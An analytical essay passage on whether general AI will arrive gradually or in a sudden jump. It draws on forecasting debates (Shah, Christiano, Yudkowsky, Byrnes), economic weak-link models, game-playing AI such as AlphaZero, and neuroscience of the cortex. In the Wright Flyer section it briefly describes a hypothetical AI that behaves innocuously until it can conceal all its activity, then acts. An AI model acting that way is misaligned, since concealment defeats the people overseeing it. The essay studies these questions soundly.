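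The claim about substitutes follows from ordinary statistics. If 100 contributions are independent and equally uncertain, the spread of their average is one tenth of the spread of a single contribution. But Shah and colleagues expect the contributions to be only partly independent, which weakens the effect. With a correlation of 0.2 between every pair, the spread of the average is 46 percent of the spread of a single contribution, and adding thousands more would lower it only to about 45 percent.

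The claim about complements fails at the last bottleneck. After researchers solve the first of ten missing parts, nine others still hold the system back, but nothing does once they solve the tenth, so general ability could jump at that point. The smooth record so far is also weaker evidence against a jump than it looks. Under the minimum rule, which limits a system to the level of its weakest part, the first nine solutions would produce no jump even if the tenth would.

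Real abilities are rarely either perfect or absent, which supports Shah and colleagues' argument. If the ten qualities are at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 1, perfecting the weakest raises the minimum only from 0.1 to 0.2, because the next weakest then sets the limit. But if nine are at 0.9 and one is at 0.1, perfecting that one raises the minimum from 0.1 to 0.9. Improving a single quality can raise the minimum by no more than the gap between the weakest and the second weakest. An AI system with many scattered weaknesses is therefore less likely to improve suddenly than one with a single deep weakness. It is hard to tell which description fits current systems, because several apparent weaknesses could have the same cause. For example, an inability to learn on the job could show up as poor planning, repeated mistakes and bad judgement about an employer's wishes.

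Steven Byrnes, in *Foom and Doom 1*, objects that gradualists often answer any example of an ingredient that could improve very quickly by saying that something else will hold progress back. That may be true of any one ingredient, but it can't be true of all of them. Smooth progress requires some particular bottleneck that is itself slow to remove, and the general argument about complements doesn't identify one.

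Shah and colleagues consider specific ways a jump might occur and find thresholds the most convincing. Many abilities might become available together once reasoning reaches a certain level of coherence. They compare this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before answering. The technique helps only models above a certain size, but that size is only where it overtakes ordinary prompting, and average performance with it improves smoothly as models grow. They add that other technologies also have thresholds and that jumps in them are rare, so they expect crossing one in AI to have minimal effect.

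A cautious reader might reasonably find the example less reassuring than the conclusion suggests. A language model works without chain-of-thought prompting, so the technique is not a part whose absence makes all the others useless. Shah and colleagues do allow for one large exception. A sufficiently radical change of method could create an entirely new set of subproblems with a different rate of progress, and they would then have to rethink their approach to safety from the beginning.

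### Whether people can fill the gap

In practice, a person can supply what an incomplete AI system lacks, a possibility that the missing-part argument tends to leave out. Suppose a job has ten steps that each take a worker one hour. If AI does five of them at negligible cost, the worker can complete twice as many jobs. If it does eight, the worker can complete five times as many, and if it does nine, ten times as many. The steps are strict complements, because the job is worthless if any step is left out. But a system that can do nine of the ten is still worth a great deal, because workers can move their time to the step it can't do.

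This kind of help is the main reply to one argument for a jump reviewed in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which found none of the arguments convincing. The argument is that a machine able to replace a person at every part of a task will already be much better at some parts. For example, by the time driverless cars are safe enough for every road, they might be far better than drivers at noticing bicycles, so cycling could suddenly become safer when they arrive. AI Impacts replies that technology seldom has to replace a person all at once. Drivers already use computers to find their way, so navigation won't improve suddenly when computers start driving. AI Impacts concedes that some skills can't be shared, since a computer that reacts quickly but can't drive safely can't make a human driver react faster.

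Some tasks seem easier than others to divide between people and machines. A lawyer can check a draft that a machine wrote overnight. But nobody can usefully add judgement to a decision that takes a tenth of a second, and it may be nearly as hard to add it to a scientific idea that depends on holding a hundred facts in mind at once. A machine's missing abilities would matter most in tasks like these.

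Early versions of general AI might also be useless, much as half a word processor is no use to a typist. AI Impacts doubts that this would lead to a jump that matters. If general AI suddenly brought an ability that transformed the economy, some broader measure that people had long been trying to improve, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, would also have to jump. Jumps in such measures are rare.

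It also gives an economic reason for expecting the things people care about to improve smoothly. Suppose existing guns fire bullets at 100 metres a second, and guns that fired them at just over 500 would be a hundred times more useful. Manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Buyers would get a far better gun at a far higher price, so speed would jump but value for money wouldn't. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern fairly well, since they were a jump in explosive power for their weight but not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

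Rice asks whether this reply assumes that people know where the threshold is, and I think that is the right objection. The gunmakers in the example know to aim for 500 metres a second. But if nobody knows which improvement would complete a general intelligence, nobody can spend on it in proportion to the gain, and the winner might get that improvement cheaply.

Some technologies were useful even while many parts were missing. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* gives the example of SIGGRAPH, an annual computer graphics conference. In the 1980s and 1990s, its film show included an important component each year that had been missing the year before, such as shadows or diffuse lighting. The earlier pictures were worse without these components, but they were still usable. Tomasik expects AI to develop similarly. After studying cognitive science, he came to see the brain as a combination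 of rather simple algorithms, and thought that broad AI could emerge from narrow programs if people combined them in the right way. He expects abilities to accumulate in small steps even in a secret government project. However, the missing part may be knowing how to combine the programs.

The essay *AGI is not a milestone* goes further and denies that any threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts. It argues that if AGI were so momentous, it should be obvious when somebody has built it. However, this claim is mainly about impact rather than capability.

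### Prototypes and the Wright Flyer

Christiano argued in 2018 that a slightly worse AI will come before a very capable one and will already transform the world. This argument doesn't depend on how many parts intelligence has. He said that Hanson's claims about messy systems with many parts were irrelevant to his conclusion, and that he disagreed with many of them. His argument relies on developers trying to make AI useful. They trade off breadth, speed and other qualities, and the best available compromise usually improves a little at a time.

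In September 2021 Yudkowsky rejected the inference in Christiano's essay that similar technology would have similar effects. He argued that a system with 19 of 20 crucial insights need not have 95 percent of the finished system's ability. The Wright brothers' prototypes before the Flyer were not just slightly slower aeroplanes. An almost self-sustaining nuclear pile preceded the first self-sustaining one by only about an hour. He asked which company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. He also described a threshold in an AI's circumstances rather than in its design. A system that could conceal only 95 percent of what it was doing would have reason to do nothing suspicious, but it would have reason to act once it could conceal everything, so a small gain in ability could cause a large change in behaviour.

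In the discussions that followed, Christiano said he expected AI to develop like computers, semiconductors, aeroplanes, cars, solar panels and almost everything else, and that Yudkowsky seemed to expect it to develop like nuclear weapons. Christiano drew the opposite lesson from the Wright Flyer: it had to become much better before it was important, and aviation grew into an industry as it improved. Few people had worked on flight, he said, because the early product was worth so little. He thought large surprises came mostly from neglected areas and became rarer as a technology attracted money. He granted that DeepMind's programs for the board game Go had ended up perhaps ten years ahead of the earlier trend, but said very few people had been working on Go.

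Christiano treated the atomic bomb as the outer limit of what was plausible. Even the bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35 percent of the world's munitions spending. He estimated that a few more years and a few tens of billions more would have produced a significant but not absurd improvement in destruction per dollar. Yudkowsky replied that people who like smooth graphs can always find industries that have them, and can often find a measure that makes a surprise look predictable afterwards.

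Yudkowsky and Christiano both accepted that an AI able to improve itself to superintelligence in two hours would come after one that needed two years, but they disagreed about how long after. Christiano guessed that the time required would halve each year, which would put the two systems about 13 years apart, so the slower one would have finished long before the faster one existed. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the discussion, suggested that their real disagreement was about how long the first system able to do it at all would take. Until that system exists, the time required is infinite. Yudkowsky expected it to fall straight from infinity to something short, while Christiano expected it to fall to something long and then shrink. Yudkowsky's position is a form of the missing-part argument, since a system without the part never reaches superintelligence, however long it runs.

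A later exchange was about how much the history of other inventions can tell us about this. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague, could think of no physical mechanism that would make the first version of every invention unimportant. He argued that the effects of the first general AI would depend on how general intelligence works, just as those of the first nuclear bomb depended on nuclear physics. Rohin Shah, later first author of the Google DeepMind paper, answered that if about one technology in twenty had a sudden large effect, he would start with a 5 percent probability for AI and change it only for a specific reason. New physics would have been such a reason for the bomb, but he saw no comparable difference between general intelligence and existing neural networks. The disagreement had shifted from prototypes to whether current AI is an early version of general intelligence or a different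 kind of thing.

### How much real work depends on its weakest part

Yudkowsky also said that a self-driving car that can handle 99 percent of road situations is almost worthless economically. He conceded that a new city could gain a great deal from the same cars by fencing off its roads and banning all other cars, but he didn't expect governments to allow it. The missing 1 percent would not matter in that city, so how strongly abilities complement each other depends partly on how much people are willing to change the surroundings to suit the machine.

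The economist Michael Kremer gave the product rule its best-known application in 1993. His O-ring model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, a worker's quality is the share of a product's value that survives that worker's task, and output depends on all the workers' qualities multiplied together. If nine workers are at 0.99, raising the tenth from 0.5 to 0.99 adds 0.45 to the product of the ten qualities. If the other nine are at 0.5, the same improvement adds only 0.001. Firms with excellent workers will therefore pay more for another one than firms with poor workers will.

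Applied to AI, the model partly supports each side. Repairing the last weakness becomes far more valuable as the rest of the system improves, which supports the missing-part argument. But developers can see that value too, and they will work hard on a known weakness well before anyone fixes it completely. A jump is most likely when they have misidentified the weakness or when partial repairs don't help.

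The minimum and the sum are extremes, and economists usually work with something in between. Research on "weak links", including work by the economist Charles Jones, often uses a formula that can be adjusted to penalize weak parts more or less heavily. It raises each part's quality to a power *r*, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/*r*. When *r* is 1, this is the ordinary average, and as *r* falls toward negative infinity, it approaches the minimum. The table applies the formula to a system with nine parts of quality 1 and one weak part.

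| Strength of complementarity | Weak part at 0.1 | Weak part at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| none (*r* = 1) | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| moderate (*r* = −1) | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| strong (*r* = −4) | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| strict (the minimum) | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Even when the parts are only moderate complements, a system's overall score can hide how close it is to completion. If nine of ten parts are finished and the weak part is at 0.01, the overall score is 0.09. Raising the weak part to 0.1, which is still bad, makes the overall score nearly six times as high.

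Nobody has measured *r* for the abilities that make up general intelligence. The economic evidence is about how easily information can replace other inputs across the whole economy. William Nordhaus, whose work Shah and colleagues summarise, treats this as the key to very rapid growth, and concludes from the data so far that such growth is probably a century or more away. That suggests the economy's inputs are fairly strong complements, but it is weak evidence about how memory and planning combine within one machine.

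Weak links, the tasks that hold back overall output, also don't rule out a sudden change when AI becomes able to do the last of them. If AI does 90 percent of the work at negligible cost and people must do the rest, output per worker can rise at most tenfold, and if it does 99 percent, at most a hundredfold. Once AI does everything, human labour no longer limits output, and a forecaster who expected weak links to keep growth slow will need to identify another limit, such as energy or raw materials.

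## When one method solves several problems at once

The 1 in 10 trillion chance of solving all ten problems in one year depends on the problems being independent. They would not be independent if there were a *general method*, a technique that makes progress on several of them without being redesigned for each.

### A small shared cause

Suppose that one percentage point of each problem's 5 percent yearly chance of being solved now comes from a general method. Each year there is a 2 percent chance that somebody discovers the method, and in the year of discovery each problem has a 50 percent chance of being solved. Specialised work supplies the other four percentage points, which requires a chance of just over 4 percent per problem in years when the method isn't discovered. Someone watching a single problem would see no difference from the original example.

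| Solutions in one year | Independent problems | With the general method |
|---|---|---|
| three or more | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| five or more | 0.006% | 1.2% |
| all ten | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 51,000 |

The average is still one solution every two years. The chance of three or more in a year only roughly doubles, because specialised work sometimes produces three anyway. Specialised work almost never produces five, so the chance of five or more rises about 200 times, and nearly all of that chance comes from the method.

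This kind of dependence is hard to see in advance. The yearly correlation between any two of the problems is less than 0.09. In more than half of all thirty-year periods, the method would not arrive, and a historian of one of those periods would find scattered, steady progress and might well conclude that the problems were independent.

The result depends on how broad the method is. A narrower method that arrives in 5 percent of years and solves each problem with probability one fifth also adds one percentage point to each problem's yearly chance of being solved, but it raises the chance of five or more solutions only to about 0.17 percent. The result depends even more on how fast the method spreads. If all the problems the broad method can solve are solved in the year it arrives, the chance of five or more solutions that year is 62 percent. If they are solved at random times over five years,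 the chance in the first year is about 0.7 percent.

The figures are invented, but AI has had several general methods, and their breadth and speed are partly a matter of record.

### One program for 49 Atari games

In February 2015 DeepMind published a program called DQN that learned to play video games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. It combined a deep neural network, which is a program made of many layers of simple connected units, with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more reward. DQN received only the pixels on the screen, the available actions and the score (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015, *From Pixels to Actions*). DeepMind used the same network design and settings for every game, from boxing to car racing, but trained a separate copy for each, so the copy that played Boxing had no training in Breakout.

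DQN beat earlier machine learning methods in 43 of 49 games. In more than half of the 49, it scored above 75 percent on a scale where random play is 0 and a professional games tester's score is 100. If random play earns 200 points and the tester earns 1,200, a program needs 950 to reach 75 percent.

Yudkowsky thought DeepMind's Atari program was evidence against Hanson. Hanson had written, in a passage that Tomasik quotes, that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw one choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, replied that the program was such a case. He said DeepMind had a single architectural insight and found it easier to throw away the existing expertise and recreate it from scratch than to hire experts on each game or buy modules from companies that specialised in one kind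 of game. Yudkowsky credited the program with superhuman play on dozens of games, which is more than DeepMind's summary claims.

Tomasik accepts that a new general tool sometimes makes a whole set of specialised tools obsolete, but he thinks Atari is a weak example of this because hardly anyone had been under pressure to write strong programs for most of these games. Where somebody did try, specialisation still helped. DQN played Ms. Pac-Man below the human level, and in 2017 a team at Microsoft beat the game by working on it alone. Their system divided the game among more than 150 small agents, each handling one thing, such as a single pellet or ghost.

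Tomasik also points to Montezuma's Revenge, on which DQN scored 0 percent. A player has to climb ladders, avoid a skull and reach a key before earning any points, so a program that starts with random moves almost never gets a reward to learn from. Researchers later made progress by adding "curiosity", a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Tomasik sees this as an example of the usual pattern of small improvements.

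It took about five years to master the games that the 2015 design had played poorly. MuZero, which DeepMind presented in late 2019, used one algorithm for Go, chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Atari games, but it scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge. The following spring, Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, noted DeepMind's announcement that its Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games in the usual benchmark. She thought this was probably enough to settle one of the predictions in a 2016 survey. Agent57 added several techniques to the 2015 design, including a form of curiosity and a way to adjust how much it explored, and DeepMind still trained it on each game separately. The original insight had worked for many games at once, but the hardest ones needed further inventions.

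Tomasik's last reply is that games are far simpler than the world. A program can see all of Space Invaders or a Go board as a grid, and it chooses from a short list of actions. In real life the choices are nearly unlimited. He says there are more possible strings of under 50 letters than atoms in the observable universe. That example is less convincing now, because language models write one short piece of text at a time and never have to choose among all the possible strings at once. His broader point is stronger, because a program can easily play a million games and get an exact score for each, but nobody can practise running a hospital that way.

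### From Go to chess in two months

Yudkowsky's other example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. As far as he knew, it used very little of the detailed work in earlier Go programs, apart from Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that explores promising sequences of moves. The Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* describes a less purely general approach, in which DeepMind trained AlphaGo in several phases, gave its search some hand-made features, and used a relatively large team and a lot of computing power. The program also began by learning from a database of human games, as Yudkowsky acknowledged.

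AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, dropped the human games and learned only by playing against itself. Because Go's rules are the same when the board is rotated or reflected, it could still turn each position into eight training examples. AlphaZero, which followed less than two months later, did not use this trick and learned chess and shogi as well as Go.

The chess program it replaced, the world champion Stockfish, was a collection of separate solutions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists some of its parts: hand-made measures of pawn structure, king safety, trapped pieces and pairs of bishops; a special search for unfinished captures; and rules for deciding which lines of play to ignore. People had refined programs of this kind for decades.

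AlphaZero had one neural network in place of all the hand-made measures. Given a position, the network produces a forecast *v* of the result and a set of probabilities **p** for the possible moves. The search uses both to look ahead and arrives at its own, better probabilities **π**. When the game ends with a result *z* (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), training adjusts the network's values *θ* to reduce this quantity:

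(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The formula's first term penalises wrong forecasts. The second pushes the network's suggested moves towards those the search selected, and the third keeps the adjustable values from growing too large. The formula doesn't refer to pawns or stones, so DeepMind could quickly move it from one game to another.

Each game still required some work. According to *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the fuller 2018 account, the programmers supplied the rules, a way to represent the board and the moves, and a few settings. They also trained a new copy for each game, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games. Training took 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go.

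AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, winning 155 and losing 6, though it examined only a thousandth as many positions per second. Because the other games were draws, this result corresponds to a lead of only about 50 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use to rate strength. The same method also won 91 percent of its games against the shogi champion program Elmo and 61 percent of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. It replaced decades of specialised work with a few hours of training, but it didn't make computer chess dramatically stronger. A large gain in generality can therefore come with a small gain in performance on any one task.

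AI Impacts asks whether anyone had been trying to play several games with one system, since a jump on a neglected measure is weak evidence about AI in general. Some people had tried. Silver and colleagues describe earlier general game-playing programs as comparatively weak, and *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first to show that a program could be both general and strong. Hanson replied to the earlier AlphaGo Zero that one lumpy case does little to change a record of mostly small advances. But AlphaZero does damage the premise that the problems are independent, because a careful list of problems drawn up in 2010 would have had separate entries for champion-level chess, shogi and Go, and one method handled all three.

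### Vision, speech, translation and language

These games all have exact rules and a clear winner. General methods have spread more slowly outside games. Ott (2019), in *Questions to Guide the Future of Artificial Intelligence Research*, describes how researchers had divided intelligence into separate abilities, such as seeing or understanding speech, and built a field around each with its own data, methods and benchmarks. Ott doubted that combining the results would produce general intelligence. By 2019, however, deep learning (the training of deep neural networks) had taken over most of these fields.

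In 2012 a deep network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton identified objects in photographs with an error rate of 15.3 percent in the main annual contest, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Several speech laboratories were adopting deep networks at about the same time. At first the laboratories used them only to match sounds to units of speech, and kept their old pronunciation dictionaries and other machinery for years. Researchers showed in 2014 that neural networks could also translate whole sentences, and Google began replacing its older translation system in 2016.

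The method came to dominate three fields in roughly four years. All three used the same basic procedure for training a network and ran it on graphics chips. Each needed its own data, since a million labelled photographs don't help with translating French, and at first the networks for images and sentences had different designs. In 2017 Google researchers introduced a new design for translation, the transformer, which became common in all three fields over the next five years or so.

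Within language processing, the change went further. Researchers had built separate systems to answer questions, judge whether a review was favourable, or decide whether one sentence followed from another. In 2018 Google's BERT set new records on eleven such tasks. Its developers trained one network on a large amount of general text, then added a small layer and trained it a little more for each task. In 2020 OpenAI tested GPT-3 on many tasks without further training, giving it only an instruction and a few examples, though it often did worse than systems prepared for the task. By 2023 people were using general chatbots for most of these jobs. The change again took four or five years to spread, but by the end a single trained system could do work that had once required many.

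Progress was fastest in the most recent case. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning. It did better than earlier models at competition mathematics, programming contests and graduate-level science questions. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method. Training that rewarded only correct answers and the required format raised the score of one of its models from 15.6 to 71 percent on a difficult American mathematics contest for school pupils.

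General models soon began to compete with specialised systems. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with two programs built for mathematics, but people had to translate the problems into a formal language first. A year later the company reached the gold-medal standard with a version of its general language model that read the problems in ordinary English.

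The method needs tasks whose results can be checked. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run tests on computer code, but no program can reliably score a legal strategy or a letter of condolence. Developers have extended the method to searching the web and operating software by building practice environments, and by 2026 it was a routine part of training leading models. Models improved at the first few subjects within months, but progress in the rest has depended on how quickly people can devise suitable practice.

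### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, drew a general rule from the earlier cases in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers, he wrote, keep building their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This is satisfying and helps for a while, but progress eventually stalls. Then a general approach based on search or learning overtakes those programs by using much more computing power. The lesson is bitter because the people who understood the subject best lose out. Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and vision.

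If Sutton is right, the subproblems of intelligence aren't independent, because cheaper computing helps with all of them. But computing power has grown fairly steadily, and each field has switched to general methods once it had enough computing power to use them. In the ten-problem example, every problem's yearly chance of being solved would rise slowly, with no single year in which half of them were solved. The bitter lesson is therefore much better evidence against independence than for a sudden jump in capability.

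The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within days. He argued that the successful systems still relied on human ingenuity, which had moved into choosing the data and designing the networks. Vision networks, for example, worked well partly because people had designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture. Brooks also doubted that computing would keep getting cheaper at the old rate.

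AlphaZero is a partial answer to the point about design. It used the type of network Brooks had in mind, which suits Go because a local pattern of stones means much the same anywhere on the board. It suits chess less well, since a pawn's options depend on its row and a queen can cross the board in one move. Silver and colleagues used it for chess anyway, and it beat Stockfish. A close match between the network's design and the game was evidently not essential for chess, though such a match may save computing power.

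Sutton isn't sure that language models follow his rule. In a 2025 interview he said that they use enormous amounts of computation but also absorb a great deal of human knowledge from text people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Whether or not they do, language models appear general partly because billions of people had already written down solutions to many separate problems.

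### One algorithm, one system or one discovery

People arguing about whether intelligence is "one thing" often conflate three claims: that a single learning algorithm can produce all the abilities involved, that a single trained system can have them all, and that a single discovery will deliver many of them within a short time. Only the third bears directly on how suddenly general intelligence would arrive.

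A single algorithm can take decades to produce results. The standard procedure for training neural networks became widely known in 1986, but networks trained with it didn't win the photograph contest until 26 years later, mostly because researchers lacked data and computing power. In its review of the "one algorithm" argument, AI Impacts writes that if researchers don't yet have the right algorithm, finding it might cause a jump. If they already have it, they mainly need more hardware, which would normally mean gradual progress. AI Impacts considers the argument weak in either form, because few of the many simple things people have invented caused jumps.

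A single trained system can also come at the end of a gradual process, after specialised systems have learned many of its tasks separately. In 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, one network that handled 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, describing pictures and controlling a robot arm. It learned most of the game and robot tasks by imitating recordings of other agents, many of which DeepMind had trained for one task each.

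A discovery could bring several abilities at once even if they belonged to separate systems with different algorithms. A much better way to store memories, for example, might improve chatbots, robots and chess programs in the same year.

Having one trained system matters indirectly, because it lets discoveries spread faster. In 2012, each field had to collect its own data and build its own networks before it could benefit from deep learning. Today, when a developer improves the training of a general language model, the new version can reach every user and every kind of task on the day it is released. The next general method may therefore spread faster than deep learning did. How much each task gains still depends on whether improvement in one ability carries over to others, and correlated benchmark scores can help show whether it does.

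### Many tools in one box

Generality might come from a set of narrow tools that people or machines reuse. A carpenter builds both wardrobes and chests of drawers with a saw, a drill and a screwdriver, each of which does one small job. On this view, people can do theoretical physics, which evolution never selected for, because they combine old mental tools in new ways. If so, the fact that one mind can do many things is no evidence that it has a single general method. The general methods in AI look a little like toolboxes.

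DQN depended on experience replay, which stores past play and trains the network on samples of it. Kumaran and Hassabis report that DQN performed far worse without it. Ott lists it among the techniques that researchers developed by picking one human ability at a time and building a mechanism for it. AlphaZero combines a learned network with a separate search procedure. Tomasik argued that real-world AI would have to rely on outside tools such as Google's search engine, because no simple system could reproduce the search engine's data and fine-tuning. Current chatbots do use search engines.

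People usually raise the toolbox objection to argue for gradual progress, but whether it supports that conclusion depends on how many tools each task needs. Suppose there are ten tools and, for every combination of a given size, one task that needs exactly those tools.

| Tools finished | Tasks that need one tool | Tasks that need three | Tasks that need five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 8% | 0.4% |
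| 8 of 10 | 80% | 47% | 22% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If each task needs only one tool, every new tool adds the same number of tasks, but if each task needs five, the tenth tool doubles the number of tasks the system can do. This is true even if researchers found the ten tools independently and years apart. The tasks are closely linked because they share tools, although the tools are unrelated.

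With a hundred tools, the effect nearly disappears. If each task needs five of them, the last tool adds only 5 percent of the tasks. Hanson's picture of hundreds of specific kinds of learning therefore implies gradual progress, provided that an ordinary task uses only a few of them. If most valuable work needs a large share of the tools at once, most of the gain could still come near the end, even with hundreds of small, independent tools.

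## Evidence from brains and evolution

The human brain is the only general intelligence available to study, so it is the natural place to test whether general intelligence requires solving many distinct, hard subproblems. People use it to cook, prove theorems and run companies, and those skills may come from a single learning procedure or from hundreds of mechanisms that evolved separately. Even if the brain does rely on hundreds of mechanisms, a machine might not need all of them.

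### One sheet of cortex

The cerebral cortex, the folded sheet on the outside of the brain, does much of the work of seeing, speaking and planning. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of it carries out the same basic operation. Most of the cortex has about six layers, with similar types of cells wired in similar ways, and the pattern repeats in narrow columns across the sheet. In his view, one area handles sight and another handles hearing because they receive input from different nerves. If he is right, evolution needed only one good design, which it could copy.

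If he was right, auditory cortex that receives signals from the eyes should come to work like visual cortex. Researchers tested this in newborn hamsters and ferrets, using surgery described in the review *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*. They damaged a midbrain structure where many fibres from the eyes normally end, and cut the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory thalamus, which relays them to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus. At that age, fibres from the auditory thalamus have not yet reached the cortex, so the auditory cortex developed with visual input from the start.

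Cells in normal visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle. Cells that prefer similar angles sit together in patches, which meet at points called pinwheels. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found the same arrangement in the auditory cortex of four rewired ferrets. Individual cells were as selective as those in normal visual cortex, but the map was cruder, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre compared with 4.5 in normal visual cortex. Connections within the auditory cortex had also shifted towards the pattern found in visual cortex. Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999), in *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections*, reported that the links between the two hemispheres changed too.

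The ferrets could see with their rewired auditory cortex, though not well. Sur's laboratory rewired one side of the brain in some ferrets and trained them to give one response to light and another to sound. When a light appeared where only the rewired pathway could detect it, the ferrets gave the response they had learned for light. They lost most of this ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. The ferrets could also tell wide stripes from narrow ones, but their vision was less sharp than normal.

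In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) deny that this shows cortex taking on a new function. They argue that detecting a signal is a generic operation and that auditory and visual cortex already had similar circuits. Nobody knows whether the experiment would work if the fibres went to the prefrontal cortex, which has a different structure and is important for planning. The ferrets' success with stripes goes a little beyond detecting a light, but it doesn't refute their objection. Even so, Makin and Krakauer's explanation supports much of Mountcastle's view. If the primary sensory areas all perform much the same operation on their input, seeing and hearing are one problem at that level. Their criticism is stronger against extending the idea to planning and language.

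### The visual cortex of blind people

A 1996 study found that people born blind use visual areas when they read Braille. Braille, like vision, requires distinguishing fine patterns, so the cortex might have been applying its usual operation to touch. That explanation fits less well with a 2011 finding by Rebecca Saxe and Marina Bedny, reported by MIT News, that the visual cortex of blind adults also responds to spoken language, which involves no fine spatial detail. In *Evidence from Blindness for a Cognitively Pluripotent Cortex*, Bedny (2017) notes that activity there varies with the grammar of a sentence and the difficulty of an equation. She concludes that young cortex can take on very different functions. In *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent*, Saccone, Tian and Bedny (2024) give long-range connections a larger part in determining which functions a region acquires.

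Makin and Krakauer think researchers have mistaken existing abilities for new ones. Some "visual" areas respond faintly to sound and touch in sighted people too, and blindness may merely strengthen that response. An area that responds to the sight of bodies in sighted people responds to the feel of them in blind people, so it still processes bodies. Children born with dense cataracts have gained some sight immediately after surgery, at ages up to 12, and were fooled by visual illusions. That would be surprising if their visual cortex had been fully converted to other uses.

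In hearing cats, one auditory area of the brain locates sounds. When researchers temporarily disabled this area in deaf cats by cooling it, the cats became worse at locating things by sight. Makin and Krakauer take this to mean that the area computes location, whichever sense supplies the information. This suggests a middle position, in which the brain has more than one mechanism but fewer than it has senses and skills. Saxe also takes a position between fixed areas and a cortex in which any patch can do anything.

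### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so it takes 2 bits to record, and the whole genome holds about 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and a list with a single bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, about 17,000 times as much. Genes therefore have to specify rules for growth and learning rather than each connection in an adult's brain, and experience supplies most of the detail.

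The genome's small size is good evidence against a large store of inborn knowledge but weak evidence against many inborn mechanisms. If only a tenth of the genome does anything useful, and only a tenth of that concerns how the brain computes, 7.5 megabytes remain. Divided among 300 mechanisms, that is 25 kilobytes each, or around 600 lines of computer code. AlphaZero's learning rule fits on one line, so a few hundred mechanisms would have enough space.

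Mathematics and programming put a tighter limit on the number of mental mechanisms. People have programmed computers for only about eighty years, too short a time for evolution to have built a mechanism for it. In 2020 researchers at MIT found that reading code mainly engages brain regions active in many kinds of difficult thinking. An earlier study of professional mathematicians found that advanced mathematics relies heavily on regions involved in number and space. So there must be far fewer mechanisms than skills, although a few dozen reusable mental tools would also explain these results.

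### Byrnes's undiscovered core

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, drew a much bolder conclusion in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack, and that discovering it would bring a very sharp takeoff.

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, which he regards as a roughly uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, and neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what each layer does. Byrnes reasons that if any of those theories were correct and complete, somebody could turn it into a simulation that learned languages and founded companies. Nobody has, so the algorithm has yet to be found. Language models make up for its absence with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering.

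He expects human-level AI to need very little computing power or research. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system and run it at human speed, with training taking a thousandth of the computing power that went into the leading language models of 2022. He expects that getting from the first version that does anything impressive to superintelligence would take zero to 30 person-years of research, spread over two years at most. It might even happen within a single training run.

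The prediction of a short interval depends on a difference between language models and brain-like systems. Language models became useful early because they could imitate human writing, whereas a brain-like system would have to build up its own understanding, much as AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. It would look unimportant for most of its development, since language models would already do anything it could do. By the time it could do something new, the hard part of developing it would be over, and more training would make it more capable than people. This resembles the missing-part argument, with a neglected research programme in place of the unfinished machine.

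Commenters on the essay disputed nearly every step:

- **The core may not be simple.** The brain is messier than a language model, one commenter wrote, so it can't prove that something simpler than a language model exists.
- **Engineers may already have it.** Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and AI, thinks machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Several designs quite unlike the transformer perform about as well as it does, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another commenter replied that the designs might all share a limit because they share an approach.
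- **The gap may lie outside the cortex.** Someone who had modelled the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, thought the cortex was doing roughly what transformers do. General intelligence might then be a language model with additions.
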